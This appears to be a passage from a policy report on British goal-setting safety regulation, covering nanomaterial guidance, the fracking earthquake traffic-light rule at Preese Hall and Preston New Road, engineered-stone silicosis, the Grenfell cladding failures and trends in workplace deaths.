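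The precautions were also fairly cheap for the laboratories that used most kinds of nanotube. A chemist handling less than a gram can work in a fume cupboard that the department may already own. Strict precautions against an uncertain hazard would be harder to justify if they cost millions of pounds or meant abandoning the product.

HSE's approach was flexible in law but quite prescriptive in practice. The sheet ruled out ductless fume cupboards, for example, because HSE did not think they reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable. A laboratory could in principle defend another method, but it knew what an inspector would expect. HSE widened its advice to all manufactured nanomaterials in *Using nanomaterials at work* (HSG272, 2013). Universities had already produced their own guidance in 2012 through the UK NanoSafety Partnership Group, with contributions from HSE, the kind of collaboration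 on codes that the Robens Committee had hoped for.

### Did laboratories follow the advice?

There is little evidence on this, and the best of it covers universities. In the summer of 2011, an HSE inspector visited 45 research groups at nine universities, examined their paperwork and equipment, and rated them. Wheeler and Polak (2013), in *The use of Nanomaterials in UK Universities*, reported these results:

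| What the inspector rated | None in place | Poor or very poor | Satisfactory or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| General risk assessment | 4 groups | 4 | 37 |
| COSHH assessment | 4 | 2 | 39 |
| Information and training | 0 | 6 | 39 |
| Ventilation and other engineering controls | 8 | 4 | 33 |

They concluded that most groups were controlling exposure more than adequately. This is a good result for a material without its own regulations, but about a quarter of the groups had poor engineering controls or none. Some may have needed none, since many worked with liquids. None of the nine groups that used masks had checked that they fitted, and in four groups people took their laboratory coats home to wash. The departments corrected these faults after the inspector pointed them out, which suggests that the duty worked better when an inspector checked compliance.

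The nine universities that the inspector visited may also have been better than average. HSE and its partners had sent a questionnaire to all 115 British universities, and only 19 replied, including seven of the nine.

HSE knew even less about companies. According to its *Summary of work undertaken to assess workplace exposure and control measures*, it set out to assess exposure at firms making or using nanomaterials, but only four volunteered. None of the four had written a COSHH assessment specific to nanomaterials, and all the assessments HSE's researchers reviewed needed improvement, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The Synergist's *Report Seeks to Improve Understanding of U.K. Nanomaterials Industry* (2015) adds that some of the companies saw no specific risk in their materials and had not trained staff to handle them. Four firms are too few to represent the industry, but volunteers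 were probably among the more careful.

The ratings also did not show how much anyone had inhaled. Of the 75 university departments that completed HSE's questionnaire, 66 kept COSHH assessments but only four kept records of air monitoring. Wheeler and Polak thought this might be because nanomaterials are difficult to measure.

The absence of known illness is also weak evidence of safety, because asbestos usually takes decades to cause cancer. HSENI says that work with nanomaterials does not meet the legal criteria for health surveillance, since there is no screening test and no established link with an occupational disease. It advises employers to keep a record of everyone who does this work, so that doctors could at least trace them later. Because of the uncertainty, HSE was stricter about exposure, but employers did not have to monitor exposed workers' health.

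### Would firms report what they used without being made to?

Defra (2006) consulted on a voluntary reporting scheme because it had very little evidence about the risks of nanomaterials and could not easily judge how far existing controls covered them. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) thought the scheme could usefully supplement research but not replace it.

Defra's voluntary reporting scheme opened in September 2006. Bergeson (2007) reported in *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* that Defra had six submissions by the following April and believed several more were on their way. Thirteen months later it had received only three more, according to Bergeson (2008) in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*. The scheme ended that September with eleven submissions, two of them from universities. Yet in HSE's survey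 of early 2011, 42 university departments said they had been using nanomaterials for at least four years, so most of them must have been using them while Defra was asking for information.

France made reporting compulsory from 2013 for anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year. In the first round, 933 organisations submitted 3,409 declarations covering between 243 and 422 substances, the Food Packaging Forum reports. By 2015 the annual number had risen to 14,584, according to the National Law Review.

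These figures exaggerate the difference between the two schemes. Several French firms may declare the same material as it passes from importer to distributor to user, and the French round took place years after the British scheme closed, when more firms may have been using nanomaterials. Defra also wanted evidence about risk, which takes more effort to supply than a substance's identity, quantity and use. But these differences don't easily explain a gap as large as 933 organisations against no more than eleven. The American voluntary scheme attracted more participants than Britain's, but still only 29 companies and trade associations by December 2008, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

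Compulsory reporting did not guarantee good information. The French authorities had to discard some of the first declarations as mistaken, and ANSES, the French health and safety agency, has since called for more reliable data. But the authorities could at least find the firms and ask for corrections. In 2011 HSE was still trying to learn how many British workers handled nanomaterials and in which industries. Inspectors had faced the same problem with chemical plants before Flixborough.

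### Pressure for stronger rules

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended a precautionary approach in July 2004. They thought existing regulation was broad enough for the time being, but wanted some rules changed because nobody could predict a nanoparticle's toxicity from that of larger particles of the same chemical. In the meantime, they advised factories and laboratories to treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as if they were hazardous. Hazards, a magazine for union safety representatives, complained soon afterwards that it was still "business as usual" in Britain. HSE responded quickly to the Edinburgh study, but its detailed instructions on nanotubes came more than four years after the academies' advice.

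The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent body that advised the government, published *Novel Materials in the Environment* in November 2008. It found no evidence that nanomaterials had harmed people or the environment, but was seriously concerned about the lack of testing. It opposed a general ban and thought a reporting scheme would work much better if it were compulsory, but Britain never introduced a compulsory scheme.

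Regulators elsewhere also acted on incomplete evidence, including some without a British-style general duty. Japan's labour ministry had told firms to seal or automate their processes, or install local extraction, before HSE issued its sheet, as NIOSH noted in *Nanotechnology* (2008). NIOSH recommended a limit in 2013, but it is not legally binding on American employers. HSE's prompt guidance is therefore poor evidence that Britain acted because of its goal-setting law.

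The European Union adopted something close to the academies' proposal on chemicals. Since 2020, companies registering a chemical there have had to provide separate information on its nanoscale forms, and Britain kept this requirement after leaving the EU. But registration applies only to companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year, so a laboratory making a few grams of a new nanotube is still mainly subject to COSHH and the general duties.

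Scientists have since found more reason for concern about some nanotubes. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one rigid multi-walled type, MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans, and judged the evidence inadequate to classify other nanotubes. The EU later classified multi-walled tubes above a certain length and thickness as presumed human carcinogens when inhaled. HSE still directs employers to its 2013 guide, and Britain has no exposure limit specific to nanotubes. In 2015 HSE's researchers concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to propose a measurement method on which to base such limits.

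## Why did shale gas get a numerical stop rule for earthquakes?

Earthquakes are much easier to measure than exposure to nanotubes. After a shale gas well near Blackpool caused several in 2011, the government required operators to stop pumping whenever an earthquake reached magnitude 0.5, even if they thought it was safe to continue. Nobody can feel an earthquake that small. The government set the limit that low to get warning of larger ones, but in 2019 a much larger one came three days after the operator had finished pumping.

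### How fracking caused earthquakes at Preese Hall

Shale holds gas but lets very little of it flow into a well. Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, opens cracks in the rock by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure, one section of the well at a time. The cracking itself causes tremors that only sensitive instruments can detect. A larger earthquake can happen if the fluid reaches a fault that is already under stress. The fluid's pressure reduces the force clamping the two sides of the fault together, so they slip and release energy already stored in the rock.

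The company Cuadrilla fractured the Preese Hall well in the spring of 2011. On 1 April, a magnitude 2.3 earthquake occurred about ten hours after one stage of the work. A survey three days later found that 160 feet of the well's steel casing had deformed. Cuadrilla pumped less fluid into the next stage, let it flow back quickly and caused no detectable earthquakes. The stage after that used more fluid, and a magnitude 1.5 earthquake followed on 27 May. No earthquake limit applied to the well, so Cuadrilla had been free to continue for eight weeks after the first earthquake. It then suspended the work, and the government stopped all fracking while it investigated.

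### Where the number came from

Cuadrilla's consultants agreed that the fluid had caused the earthquakes, but thought other wells were very unlikely to cause more. They proposed a traffic-light scheme, which geothermal projects already used, with a red light to stop pumping at magnitude 1.7. They estimated that an earthquake of magnitude 2.6 might damage buildings, and subtracted 0.9 because magnitudes can keep rising after pumping stops.

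The government asked three specialists to review this work. Green, Styles and Baptie (2012), in *Preese Hall Shale Gas Fracturing Review & Recommendations for Induced Seismic Mitigation*, pointed out that the largest tremor before the April earthquake had measured only 1.4. A limit of 1.7 would therefore not have halted fracturing before that earthquake. They recommended 0.5 to reduce the chance that residents would feel an earthquake and to allow for delays in detecting and responding to tremors. They did not calculate this figure, and they expected the government to adjust it with experience.

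They also rejected the consultants' reassuring forecast, because nobody had found the fault responsible or knew how many others there were. A magnitude 2.3 earthquake needs a slip of no more than about a centimetre over an area 100 metres square, so quite a small fault can cause one. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Shale gas extraction in the UK* (2012) added that surveys cannot reliably find faults that have moved the rock by less than ten metres. An operator therefore could not show in advance that a site was free of dangerous faults, and a safety case would have had to rely on guesswork. Under the traffic-light scheme, work could start anyway, and the rock's response would be used to test whether it was safe to continue.

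Green and colleagues used Britain's experience of coal mining to estimate that the largest likely earthquake would be about magnitude 3, which would alarm people nearby but was unlikely to cause structural damage. A tremor of magnitude 0.5 harms nobody, so it would be hard to justify stopping work at that level by weighing the cost against the harm from that tremor alone. The case for stopping depends on what the tremor indicates about later ones.

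### Two kinds of rule at one well

The Department of Energy & Climate Change's *Fracking UK shale* (2014) set out the bands:

| Light | Local magnitude | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 0 | Pump as planned |
| Amber | 0 to 0.5 | Proceed with caution, possibly pump more slowly, and monitor more closely |
| Red | 0.5 or above | Stop pumping immediately and reduce the pressure in the well |

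(The scale is logarithmic, so very small tremors have negative magnitudes.)

The department, DECC, ran the scheme until the Oil and Gas Authority (OGA) took over. After a red light, the operator had to wait at least 18 hours. Meanwhile, as the OGA's *Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road* explains, the regulator compared the earthquake's location, magnitude and ground motion with the fracture plan it had approved. The operator could resume if the earthquake was consistent with the plan, subject to any extra precautions.

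HSE regulated the same wells by setting goals. Regulations from 1996 require operators to design and build a well so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, no fluid can escape from it unexpectedly. The operator chooses the casing and cement, but must notify HSE at least 21 days before drilling, send it weekly reports during construction and have an independent specialist examine the design.

The two academies praised this goal-based approach and wanted operators to reduce the risks of shale gas to as low as reasonably practicable. They also recommended a traffic light system for earthquakes. Using both makes sense because engineers can choose a well's casing, test it under pressure and draw on 60 years of practice in the British oil and gas industry, but they have no choice over the faults near a well, and in 2012 they had very little experience of fracturing British shale.

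It was also somewhat unclear which regulator was responsible for earthquakes. The academies asked DECC to consider how to regulate them, and suggested that environmental permits or planning conditions might help. They wanted clearer responsibilities so that no risk would be left without a responsible regulator.

### What happened at Preston New Road

Cuadrilla began fracking again in October 2018 at Preston New Road, about four kilometres from Preese Hall. It paused voluntarily after a magnitude 0.4 tremor, which was only in the amber range, according to The Independent's *Fracking halted at Lancashire site for third time after biggest earth tremor*. Tremors of 0.76 and 0.78 followed on 26 and 27 October, and one of 1.1 on 29 October.

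Cuadrilla maintained that the tremor on 27 October was "not a red incident" because the company had not been pumping at the time, as DeSmog's *Who Decides When Fracking Starts and Stops After an 'Earthquake'?* (2018) reports. But the Oil and Gas Authority's *Update minor seismic events recorded in Preston New Road area* treated both tremors as requiring a pause. A numerical limit leaves less to argue about than a general duty, but people can still dispute when it applies.

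Schultz, Baptie and colleagues count six red lights at this first well in *Red-light thresholds for induced seismicity in the UK* (2023). The largest earthquake, on 11 December, had a magnitude of 1.6, and some people nearby felt it.

The second well caused stronger earthquakes in August 2019, with magnitudes of 1.6 on the 21st, 2.1 on the 24th and 2.9 on the 26th. All of its red-light earthquakes happened after a stage of pumping had finished, and the last came more than 72 hours after the final stage. People felt that last earthquake in Blackpool and Preston, and the British Geological Survey received 2,266 reports, including unverified claims of fine cracks in 97 homes and more obvious cracks in 50.

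Each whole step in magnitude means waves ten times as large and about 32 times as much energy. Compared with an earthquake at the limit of 0.5, the one on 26 August had

wave amplitude: 10^(2.9 − 0.5) ≈ 250 times as large

energy: 10^(1.5 × (2.9 − 0.5)) ≈ 4,000 times as much

The OGA suspended the work, and Cuadrilla abandoned the well after completing seven of its 47 planned stages. The government imposed a moratorium on fracking on 2 November 2019. It briefly lifted the moratorium in 2022, when the war in Ukraine raised fears about energy supplies, but the moratorium was in force again when Schultz and colleagues published their study in October 2023.

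### How much margin does a threshold need?

A traffic-light scheme assumes that earthquakes grow gradually enough to pass through amber before they become dangerous, and that they stop growing when pumping stops. Verdon and Bommer (2020), in *Green, yellow, red, or out of the blue?*, tested both assumptions against 35 sequences of earthquakes that fracking had caused in the United States, Canada, China and Britain. For each sequence, they looked for the biggest jump in magnitude above all earlier earthquakes, and for any increase in the maximum magnitude after pumping ended.

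| Increase in magnitude | Sequences by biggest jump | Sequences by growth after pumping |
|---|---|---|
| None | (counted in the next row) | 74% |
| Up to 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 1 to 2 | 23% | 9% |
| More than 2 | 11% | None |
| No earlier earthquake detected | 6% | Does not apply |

Both assumptions usually held, but the exceptions were large enough that Verdon and Bommer concluded the red light may need to be as much as two units below the magnitude the regulator wants to avoid. With that margin, avoiding the magnitude 2.6 that Cuadrilla's consultants thought might cause damage would have required a red light at about 0.6, very close to the British limit. A red light at 2.0 would have been enough if the regulator wanted only to avoid magnitude 4, at which Verdon and Bommer would expect minor damage to some types of building.

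This margin may be larger than most wells need. As Verdon and Bommer acknowledge, researchers tend to study the wells that cause noticeable earthquakes and ignore the many that don't.

However, the consultants' margin of 0.9 was too small. It matched the rise in maximum magnitude at Preese Hall, from 1.4 to 2.3, but at the second Preston New Road well the maximum rose by 1.3 after pumping ended, from 1.6 to 2.9, so a red light at 1.7 would have come too late there as well.

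These figures put the end of pumping three days before the 26th, which implies that Cuadrilla pumped again after the magnitude 1.6 earthquake on 21 August, already well above the limit. The scheme had detected the problem in time, but a red light led only to a pause and a review, after which work could resume. Green and colleagues had noted that the number of earthquakes above any given size rises roughly in proportion to the volume of fluid, so each restart added to the risk. A stricter test for restarting might have helped more than a lower threshold.

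### Was 0.5 too strict?

Cuadrilla complained that the rule stopped work over harmless tremors. After the magnitude 1.1 tremor, it said this level was "way below anything that can be felt at surface". Other places with shale gas allowed far larger earthquakes before operators had to stop: 4.0 around Fox Creek in Canada, 3.5 in Oklahoma and 2.7 in California, though Ohio set its limit at 1.0. British coal mines had caused earthquakes of up to 3.1, and people had put up with them for decades. The two academies also noted that quarries and building sites have limits on vibration, which is closer than magnitude to what residents experience.

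The regulator's statements partly supported the operators. In 2014 DECC justified the 0.5 limit as a useful early warning because it did not expect normal fracking to reach it. But in October 2018 the OGA said it had expected tremors like those of magnitude 0.76 and 0.78. If ordinary work often exceeds the limit, a red light is a weaker warning.

DECC had also promised to keep the limit under review, yet it was still 0.5 when the moratorium began. That is partly because nobody fractured another well in the Bowland Shale between 2011 and 2018, which left no new British experience to learn from. In 2023 Schultz and colleagues proposed red lights of between 1.2 and 2.5, depending mainly on how many people live nearby. One of those colleagues was Brian Baptie of the British Geological Survey, who had helped to recommend 0.5 in 2012. They based the new limits on what the public seemed willing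 to tolerate, which they inferred from the reaction to earlier earthquakes, including the moratorium itself. Their limits therefore reflect the politics of fracking as well as the physical danger.

The case for a fixed limit is that the operator's experts had been too optimistic. They had advised that further earthquakes were very unlikely, yet all three wells that companies fractured in the Bowland Shale caused earthquakes that people could feel. (The wells were within five kilometres of each other, so they may not be typical.) A fixed limit also let an inspector stop the work on the basis of a seismometer reading, instead of having to argue about unmapped faults with a company that was losing money while it waited.

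The OGA aimed to minimise the number of earthquakes people felt, as well as to prevent damage. Surveys that Schultz and colleagues cite found that people near such sites are far less tolerant of earthquakes from fracking than of those from other ways of extracting resources. A magnitude limit of 0.5 is very strict for preventing damage alone, but much easier to defend as a way to avoid alarming people who never agreed to the risk.

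### What a stop rule needs in order to work

A numerical stop rule requires something measurable that usually comes before the harm. Small tremors met this condition reasonably well, although in two of the 35 sequences nobody detected any before the largest earthquake. The monitoring must also be sensitive enough, and Green and colleagues wanted instruments that could reliably detect magnitude −1 tremors so that operators would see activity building up well before it reached the limit.

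A stop rule also works only if stopping takes effect before the harm occurs. In one sequence in Arkansas, the largest earthquake came 23 days after pumping ended. The remedy is to set a lower threshold, or to work in smaller steps with longer waits between them. Green and colleagues recommended waiting 12 to 24 hours after a small test injection, which would have been too short to reveal the delayed earthquake of August 2019. A rule triggered by the first cases would be almost useless for asbestos cancer, because the disease develops so slowly.

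Finally, someone must be able to stop the work and refuse to let it restart. The OGA had that power at Preston New Road, and it did not have to accept Cuadrilla's view of what counted as a red event. AI developers generally enforce their own thresholds under their safety frameworks, so they decide both whether they have reached a limit and when they may continue.

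## Where did goal-setting rules fail to control a new product?

Goal-setting law covered engineered stone in Australia and plastic-filled cladding in England throughout, but it failed to control either product's well-known hazard. Engineered stone, a kitchen worktop material, is mostly silica, and doctors have known for more than a century that silica dust scars the lungs. Hundreds of Australian workers still developed an incurable lung disease from cutting it. Plastic was also known to burn, yet plastic-filled cladding spread the fire that killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower in London in 2017.

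### An old hazard in a new worktop

Engineered stone is crushed stone bound with resin. It is typically more than 90% silica, compared with about 30% for granite and 3% for marble, according to *Dose-response relationship between lung function and chest imaging response to silica exposures*. Safe Work Australia, which develops national workplace safety policy, reports in its *Decision Regulation Impact Statement* (2023) that engineered stone arrived in Australia in the late 1990s and later held about 55% of the worktop market. It is easier to cut than granite, so less skilled workers can cut more slabs in a day. Cutting, grinding or polishing it releases dust fine enough to reach the deep lung and cause silicosis.

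Australian law already covered silica dust. Model laws dating from 2011, which every state except Victoria has adopted, follow the Robens approach. A business must eliminate risks or, if that is not reasonably practicable, minimise them so far as is reasonably practicable. Importers and manufacturers must test their products and tell users about the hazards. The laws also included some prescriptive rules, such as a limit on airborne silica of 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre, averaged over eight hours.

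According to a timeline in *Screening Workers for Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica*, doctors reported the first silicosis case linked to engineered stone in Italy in 2010 and the first Australian case in 2015. The Queensland government did not issue a safety alert until September 2018. By then, its compensation insurer had received 22 silicosis claims from the worktop industry in three weeks, Bulk Handling Review's *Silicosis warnings after disturbing practices in engineered stone benchtop industry* reported. Six of the claimants had progressive massive fibrosis, the most severe form of the disease.

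Queensland then paid for health checks. Edwards (2019), in *Accelerated Silicosis*, counted 99 confirmed cases, nearly all without symptoms, about halfway through a programme covering more than 800 workers. According to WorkSafe Queensland's *Silicosis*, 272 workers had silicosis by the end of May 2026, 38 of them in its most severe form. Programmes across Australia had screened 4,743 workers by 2023 and found probable or confirmed silicosis in about 11%.

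*Prevalence and risk factors for silicosis among a large cohort* (Hoy, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed study, covers 544 workers in Victoria who volunteered for screening. Doctors gave CT scans to the 414 who had symptoms, abnormal tests or high exposure, and diagnosed silicosis in 117, which is 28% of those scanned and at least 21% of the whole group. Volunteers may not be typical, but even a much lower rate would be alarming for a preventable disease.

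About 86% of the workers had cut, ground or polished stone without water to suppress the dust, or had worked near someone who did. Ordinary chest X-rays missed about 40% of the milder cases, so an employer who had paid for X-rays could have concluded that the workshop was safe.

### What Australia tried before the ban

Governments first made the existing duties more specific. They banned uncontrolled dry cutting, halved the exposure limit to 0.05 milligrams and ran awareness campaigns. Queensland's 2019 code of practice required employers to pay for health checks, and Victoria required a licence to work with stone containing at least 40% silica.

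Inspectors kept finding breaches. In Queensland they issued 552 notices for dry cutting, poor cleaning and inadequate protective equipment, according to OHS Career's *Cases uncovered in silicosis review*. In February 2021 an inspector in Victoria found a worker polishing a slab with a power tool while dribbling water onto it from a bottle with a hole in the lid, and the firm was fined A$5,000.

Safe Work Australia found 12 successful prosecutions since 2021. A Tasmanian firm where three workers had developed silicosis had to pay A$500,000, but the eight Victorian fines ranged from A$5,000 to A$29,000. One Victorian firm, fined A$10,000, had failed to comply with two earlier improvement notices. Some submitters to a national taskforce had complained that businesses thought they could break the law without punishment, and fines of this size would have done little to change that view.

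In February 2023 ministers agreed to more controls, including written risk plans, training and a duty to report high dust readings. They also asked Safe Work Australia to study a ban.

### Why Safe Work Australia recommended prohibition

The agency based its case on both the material and the market. Engineered stone workers made up less than 2% of Australians exposed to silica at work but the great majority of recent silicosis cases. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because governments had screened these workers far more thoroughly than miners or builders. Engineered stone workers also became ill after shorter exposure, and their disease progressed faster. Engineered stone dust contains more very small particles than natural stone dust, and its resins and metals may add to the harm.

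Between 750 and 1,250 businesses cut and installed the stone. About 44% were sole traders and another 42% had 20 or fewer employees. Few were likely to have a safety representative, and in New South Wales a third used a language other than English on the shop floor. Many owners did not understand the risk or their duties. Some suppliers made this worse with safety sheets that described the stone as "not classified as hazardous" and then disclosed that cutting it might release breathable silica.

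Safe Work Australia considered banning only stone with 40% silica or more. Of the 114 responses to its consultation, 57 supported this option and only 29 supported a complete ban. The agency rejected the compromise because there was no evidence that stone below 40% was safe, and it feared that workshops would take even less care with a product they believed to be safer. Victoria's regulator admitted that it had chosen 40% to capture most of the products on sale, not for medical reasons.

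The estimated cost of a complete ban was A$251.1 million over the time needed to introduce it and the following ten years. The agency valued each case prevented at A$4.9 million, so the ban would pay for itself if it prevented

251.1 ÷ 4.9 ≈ 51 cases

Almost all of that cost was for licensing people who work on worktops already in buildings, which the partial bans would also have required. Without the licensing, the ban would cost A$10.6 million, about the value of preventing two cases. Hoy and colleagues report that 579 cases were identified in Australia in the seven years after the first. Even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would therefore favour a ban if the ban prevented a few cases that stricter controls would not.

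The ban cost so little because most of these workshops also cut natural stone and could switch to other materials. But a workshop that gave up engineered stone on its own would have lost customers to competitors that still sold it. The general duty depends on what each firm can reasonably do, so it is a poor way to remove a popular product from a whole market.

Opponents reasonably wanted ministers to evaluate the recent controls first. They pointed out that silicosis takes years to appear, so the new cases mostly reflected old working conditions. The agency could not show from disease figures that the latest rules had failed. It relied on continuing breaches, although regulators had told it that compliance was improving. But waiting for better disease figures would have exposed more workers to silica dust.

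Ministers accepted the recommendation and banned the manufacture, supply, installation and use of engineered stone worktops, slabs and panels. The ban began in July 2024, and a ban on imports followed in January 2025, according to CMS's *Cutting it out*. Australia was the first country to impose a national ban.

### Britain kept the duty and sent more inspectors

British workshops that cut artificial stone worktops were subject to the 1974 Act and to COSHH, the regulations on hazardous substances that HSE also applied to nanotubes, but their workers still developed silicosis. Feary, Devaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial stone silicosis*, described the first eight British cases, all in men, with a median age of 34. One man had died and two needed assessment for a lung transplant. All eight had cut and polished worktops dry, with inadequate safety measures.

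HSE published its first guidance specifically on engineered stone in May 2026, about 16 years after the first reports from abroad. It had spent two years on research and talks with the industry, and found that dry methods typically exposed workers to five to ten times as much silica as wet ones. HSE now tells employers to use water on the cutting tool, control the mist, provide suitable masks, arrange health checks and switch to stone with less silica. It plans more than 1,000 inspections in a year. By the end of May it had ordered four companies to stop working with engineered stone, according to HSE's *Businesses ordered to stop work with engineered stone after failing safety inspections*.

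HSE describes dry cutting as "unacceptable", but says its guidance is "not a new law". A firm may still cut dry if it can show that another control works at least as well as water. This is how goal-setting law is supposed to work, and workshops at least now know what an inspector will expect. However, HSE found that many businesses lacked proper controls, even though the duty to control dust had applied all along.

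Britain and Australia also disagree about low-silica stone. HSE considers it less dangerous and says it is available at the same quality. Safe Work Australia said nobody had shown that it carried less risk of disease, though it accepted limited evidence that cutting it releases less silica. HSE is therefore probably right that switching reduces exposure, but the remaining exposure may still be unsafe, particularly if the substitute ingredients are also hazardous.

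In September 2026 a British minister told an MP that HSE would use its inspection findings to decide whether more restrictions were necessary, according to UK Parliament's *Silica* (2026).

### Combustible cladding in England

England's building regulations used to specify construction in detail. The Building Act 1984 and the 1985 regulations replaced most of that detail with functional requirements, which were short statements of what a building must achieve. Ministers put the specifics into guidance called Approved Documents. The regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking account of the building's height, use and position.

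The building rules that applied to Grenfell Tower were goal-setting regulation. Like the 1974 Act, they depended on a combination of a broad goal, official guidance, honest information from suppliers and an inspector who could tell whether the design met the goal. But they were separate from that Act and, unlike ALARP law, did not require builders to weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk. The Grenfell fire is therefore relevant to whether that combination works, but not to the meaning of "reasonably practicable".

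A refurbishment completed in 2016 covered Grenfell Tower with aluminium panels that had a polyethylene core. On 14 June 2017 a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen reached the cladding and spread up and around the building. The law had set a sensible functional requirement, that external walls adequately resist the spread of fire. The public inquiry concluded in its first report, in 2019, that the tower's walls had not met this requirement and had actively promoted the spread of fire.

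The guidance was much worse. For the outer surface of tall buildings, it accepted a Class 0 rating, based on small-scale tests of how a surface behaves in a fire. A panel could get this rating because of its aluminium skin, even if its plastic core would burn fiercely. Another passage restricted combustible insulation and "filler material" in tall buildings. After the fire, officials said that "filler" included the core of a panel, but many people in the industry had not read it that way.

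Designers and contractors often treated this guidance as law. Following it was evidence of legal compliance but did not guarantee it. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, recommended adding a clear warning about this to the guidance.

Defenders of goal-setting can reasonably object that the most misleading part of this system was also the most prescriptive. Class 0 was a fixed test that did not suit a newer material, which is what the Robens Committee disliked about detailed rules. But hardly anyone could tell from the word "adequately" whether a particular panel was safe on a tower block. The functional requirement had little practical meaning without the guidance, so the government needed to keep the guidance accurate.

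In 2001 a large-scale test for the government showed cladding panels with a polyethylene core burning violently, but the department responsible neither published the results nor tightened the guidance. After a fire at Lakanal House in south London killed six people in 2009, a coroner asked ministers to review the guidance. Ministers had not finished that review by the time of the Grenfell fire.

The inquiry also found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation. Arconic, which made the cladding panels, concealed test results showing how dangerous the panels were when folded into the box-like shape that the contractors used at Grenfell. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, added fire-resistant boards to a test and did not mention them in its marketing. A conscientious architect who checked the product literature would therefore have been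 falsely reassured.

Inspection should have been another safeguard. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that building control had failed to serve its purpose, and that many of the organisations involved in the refurbishment had made errors. The local council's inspectors did not stop the work. Elsewhere, developers could choose private inspectors, who had a commercial reason to please them.

In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials, with some exceptions, from the external walls of new blocks of flats, hospitals and care homes above 18 metres. The Building Safety Act 2022 added permissioning, under which a new Building Safety Regulator must approve the plans for a high-rise residential building before work starts and the finished building before residents move in. Those responsible for an occupied block must also prepare a safety case. In its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase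 2 Report Government Response One Year On*, the government accepts all the recommendations addressed to it and, by its own assessment, has made progress on guidance, product rules and enforcement.

### Was the law bad, or did nobody enforce it?

kbbreview's *Will new guidelines solve the UK’s silicosis crisis?* reports that worktop manufacturers blame the silicosis cases on unsafe working practices rather than the stone. Kevin Bampton, who heads the British Occupational Hygiene Society, attributes the most acute cases to businesses that "blatantly flout the law". On this view, the duty was sound but employers broke it. Irwin Mitchell, a law firm that represents injured workers, reaches a similar conclusion. Its *'Killer kitchen dust' crackdown* (2026) calls HSE's campaign "long overdue enforcement of obligations that have always existed".

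The first eight British patients with silicosis from engineered stone had all worked the material dry without proper protection, which no sensible reading of the general duty would allow. Replacing that duty with a numerical exposure limit would not have been enough, because American law relied on such a limit and also failed to protect workers. *Severe Silicosis in Engineered Stone Fabrication Workers* (Rose, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2019) reported 18 cases from four states, two of them fatal. In a small Los Angeles study, *Silica Hazards in Engineered Stone Countertop Production*, 13 of 19 workers were still dry cutting just before a stricter state rule took effect.

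The critics answer that a duty may suit a large chemical company but is inadequate for a market where many small firms cannot or will not interpret it. Australia had both kinds of employer, and they need different remedies. Clear guidance in several languages would help an owner who does not understand the hazard, but not one who has already ignored two improvement notices.

The form of a rule affects how much work it takes to enforce, so the two sides are also wrong to treat the law and its enforcement as entirely separate. An inspector has to measure the air over a shift to prove a breach of an exposure limit. California's later ban on all dry cutting is easier to check because anyone can see whether a saw is running dry. A ban on the product is even easier to check. Around 12 wholesalers imported the stone into Australia, so the authorities could stop most of the supply by watching them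 instead of repeatedly visiting about a thousand workshops.

Grenfell does not fit the small-firm explanation, because Arconic and Celotex were large manufacturers with technical staff and understood their own test results. Better-written guidance would have helped designers, but somebody also needed the power and expertise to obtain those results and act on them. More information would not necessarily have prevented the fire, since the government did not use its own evidence from 2001.

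HSE's inspections could help settle the argument over engineered stone. If most workshops install proper controls and keep them after the inspectors leave, the old duty will look much more like an adequate law that HSE enforced too late. If dry cutting returns, the case for a British ban will be hard to resist. HSE will need to measure dust and revisit workshops to find out, because new silicosis cases will reflect conditions from years earlier.

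## How much of the fall in workplace deaths is due to the 1974 Act?

Accidents at work killed 651 employees in Great Britain in 1974 and 126 workers in the year to March 2026. On the 1974 Act's fortieth anniversary, HSE said the fall in deaths illustrated the Act's "enormous impact", according to the trade magazine HSM. The Act probably accounts for some of the fall, but work had been getting safer for decades before it, and manufacturing's share of British jobs has since fallen by almost three-quarters.

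### What the figures count

| Year | Deaths | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 651 | Employees |
| 1980 | 440 | Employees |
| 1981 | 495 | Employees and the self-employed |
| 2005/06 | 217 | Employees and the self-employed |
| 2025/26 | 126 (provisional) | Employees and the self-employed |

The first two figures come from Statista's *Number of fatal injuries to workers in Great Britain* (2023), a copy of HSE's series, and the others from HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026). The rise in 1981 coincides with the wider coverage. The self-employed now account for about a third of the deaths, so deaths among employees alone fell from 651 to roughly 84, or by 87%. The latest total amounts to 0.37 deaths per 100,000 workers.

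The headline count of worker deaths excludes deaths in road accidents, which are a matter for the police, and deaths while travelling by air or sea. It also excludes members of the armed forces on duty and deaths from occupational disease. HSE counts deaths among members of the public separately, and recorded 104 from work-related accidents in 2025/26, not including patients and care users in England. Section 3 of the Act protects the public too, so the headline count covers only some of the people the Act is meant to protect.

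Small changes from year to year mean very little. The latest total, 126, is the lowest on record outside the pandemic years, but it is only two below the previous year's, which HSE revised up from 124 to 128. Chance alone would typically move a count of this size by about 11, its square root. A single disaster can move it much further. Deaths rose from 445 in 1987/88 to 609 in 1988/89, largely because of Piper Alpha.

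### Would deaths have fallen anyway?

*What difference did Robens make?* (Spence, 2022), by a former chief statistician at HSE, is the most careful attempt to judge the Act's effect. Spence compared rates of fatal injury rather than numbers, because employment had grown by about 30% since 1971. He adjusted the early figures for consistent coverage and averaged three years at each end so that one unusual year could not distort the result. He stopped at 2019/20 because of the pandemic. On this basis, the rate fell by 88% from 1974, or 4.8% a year.

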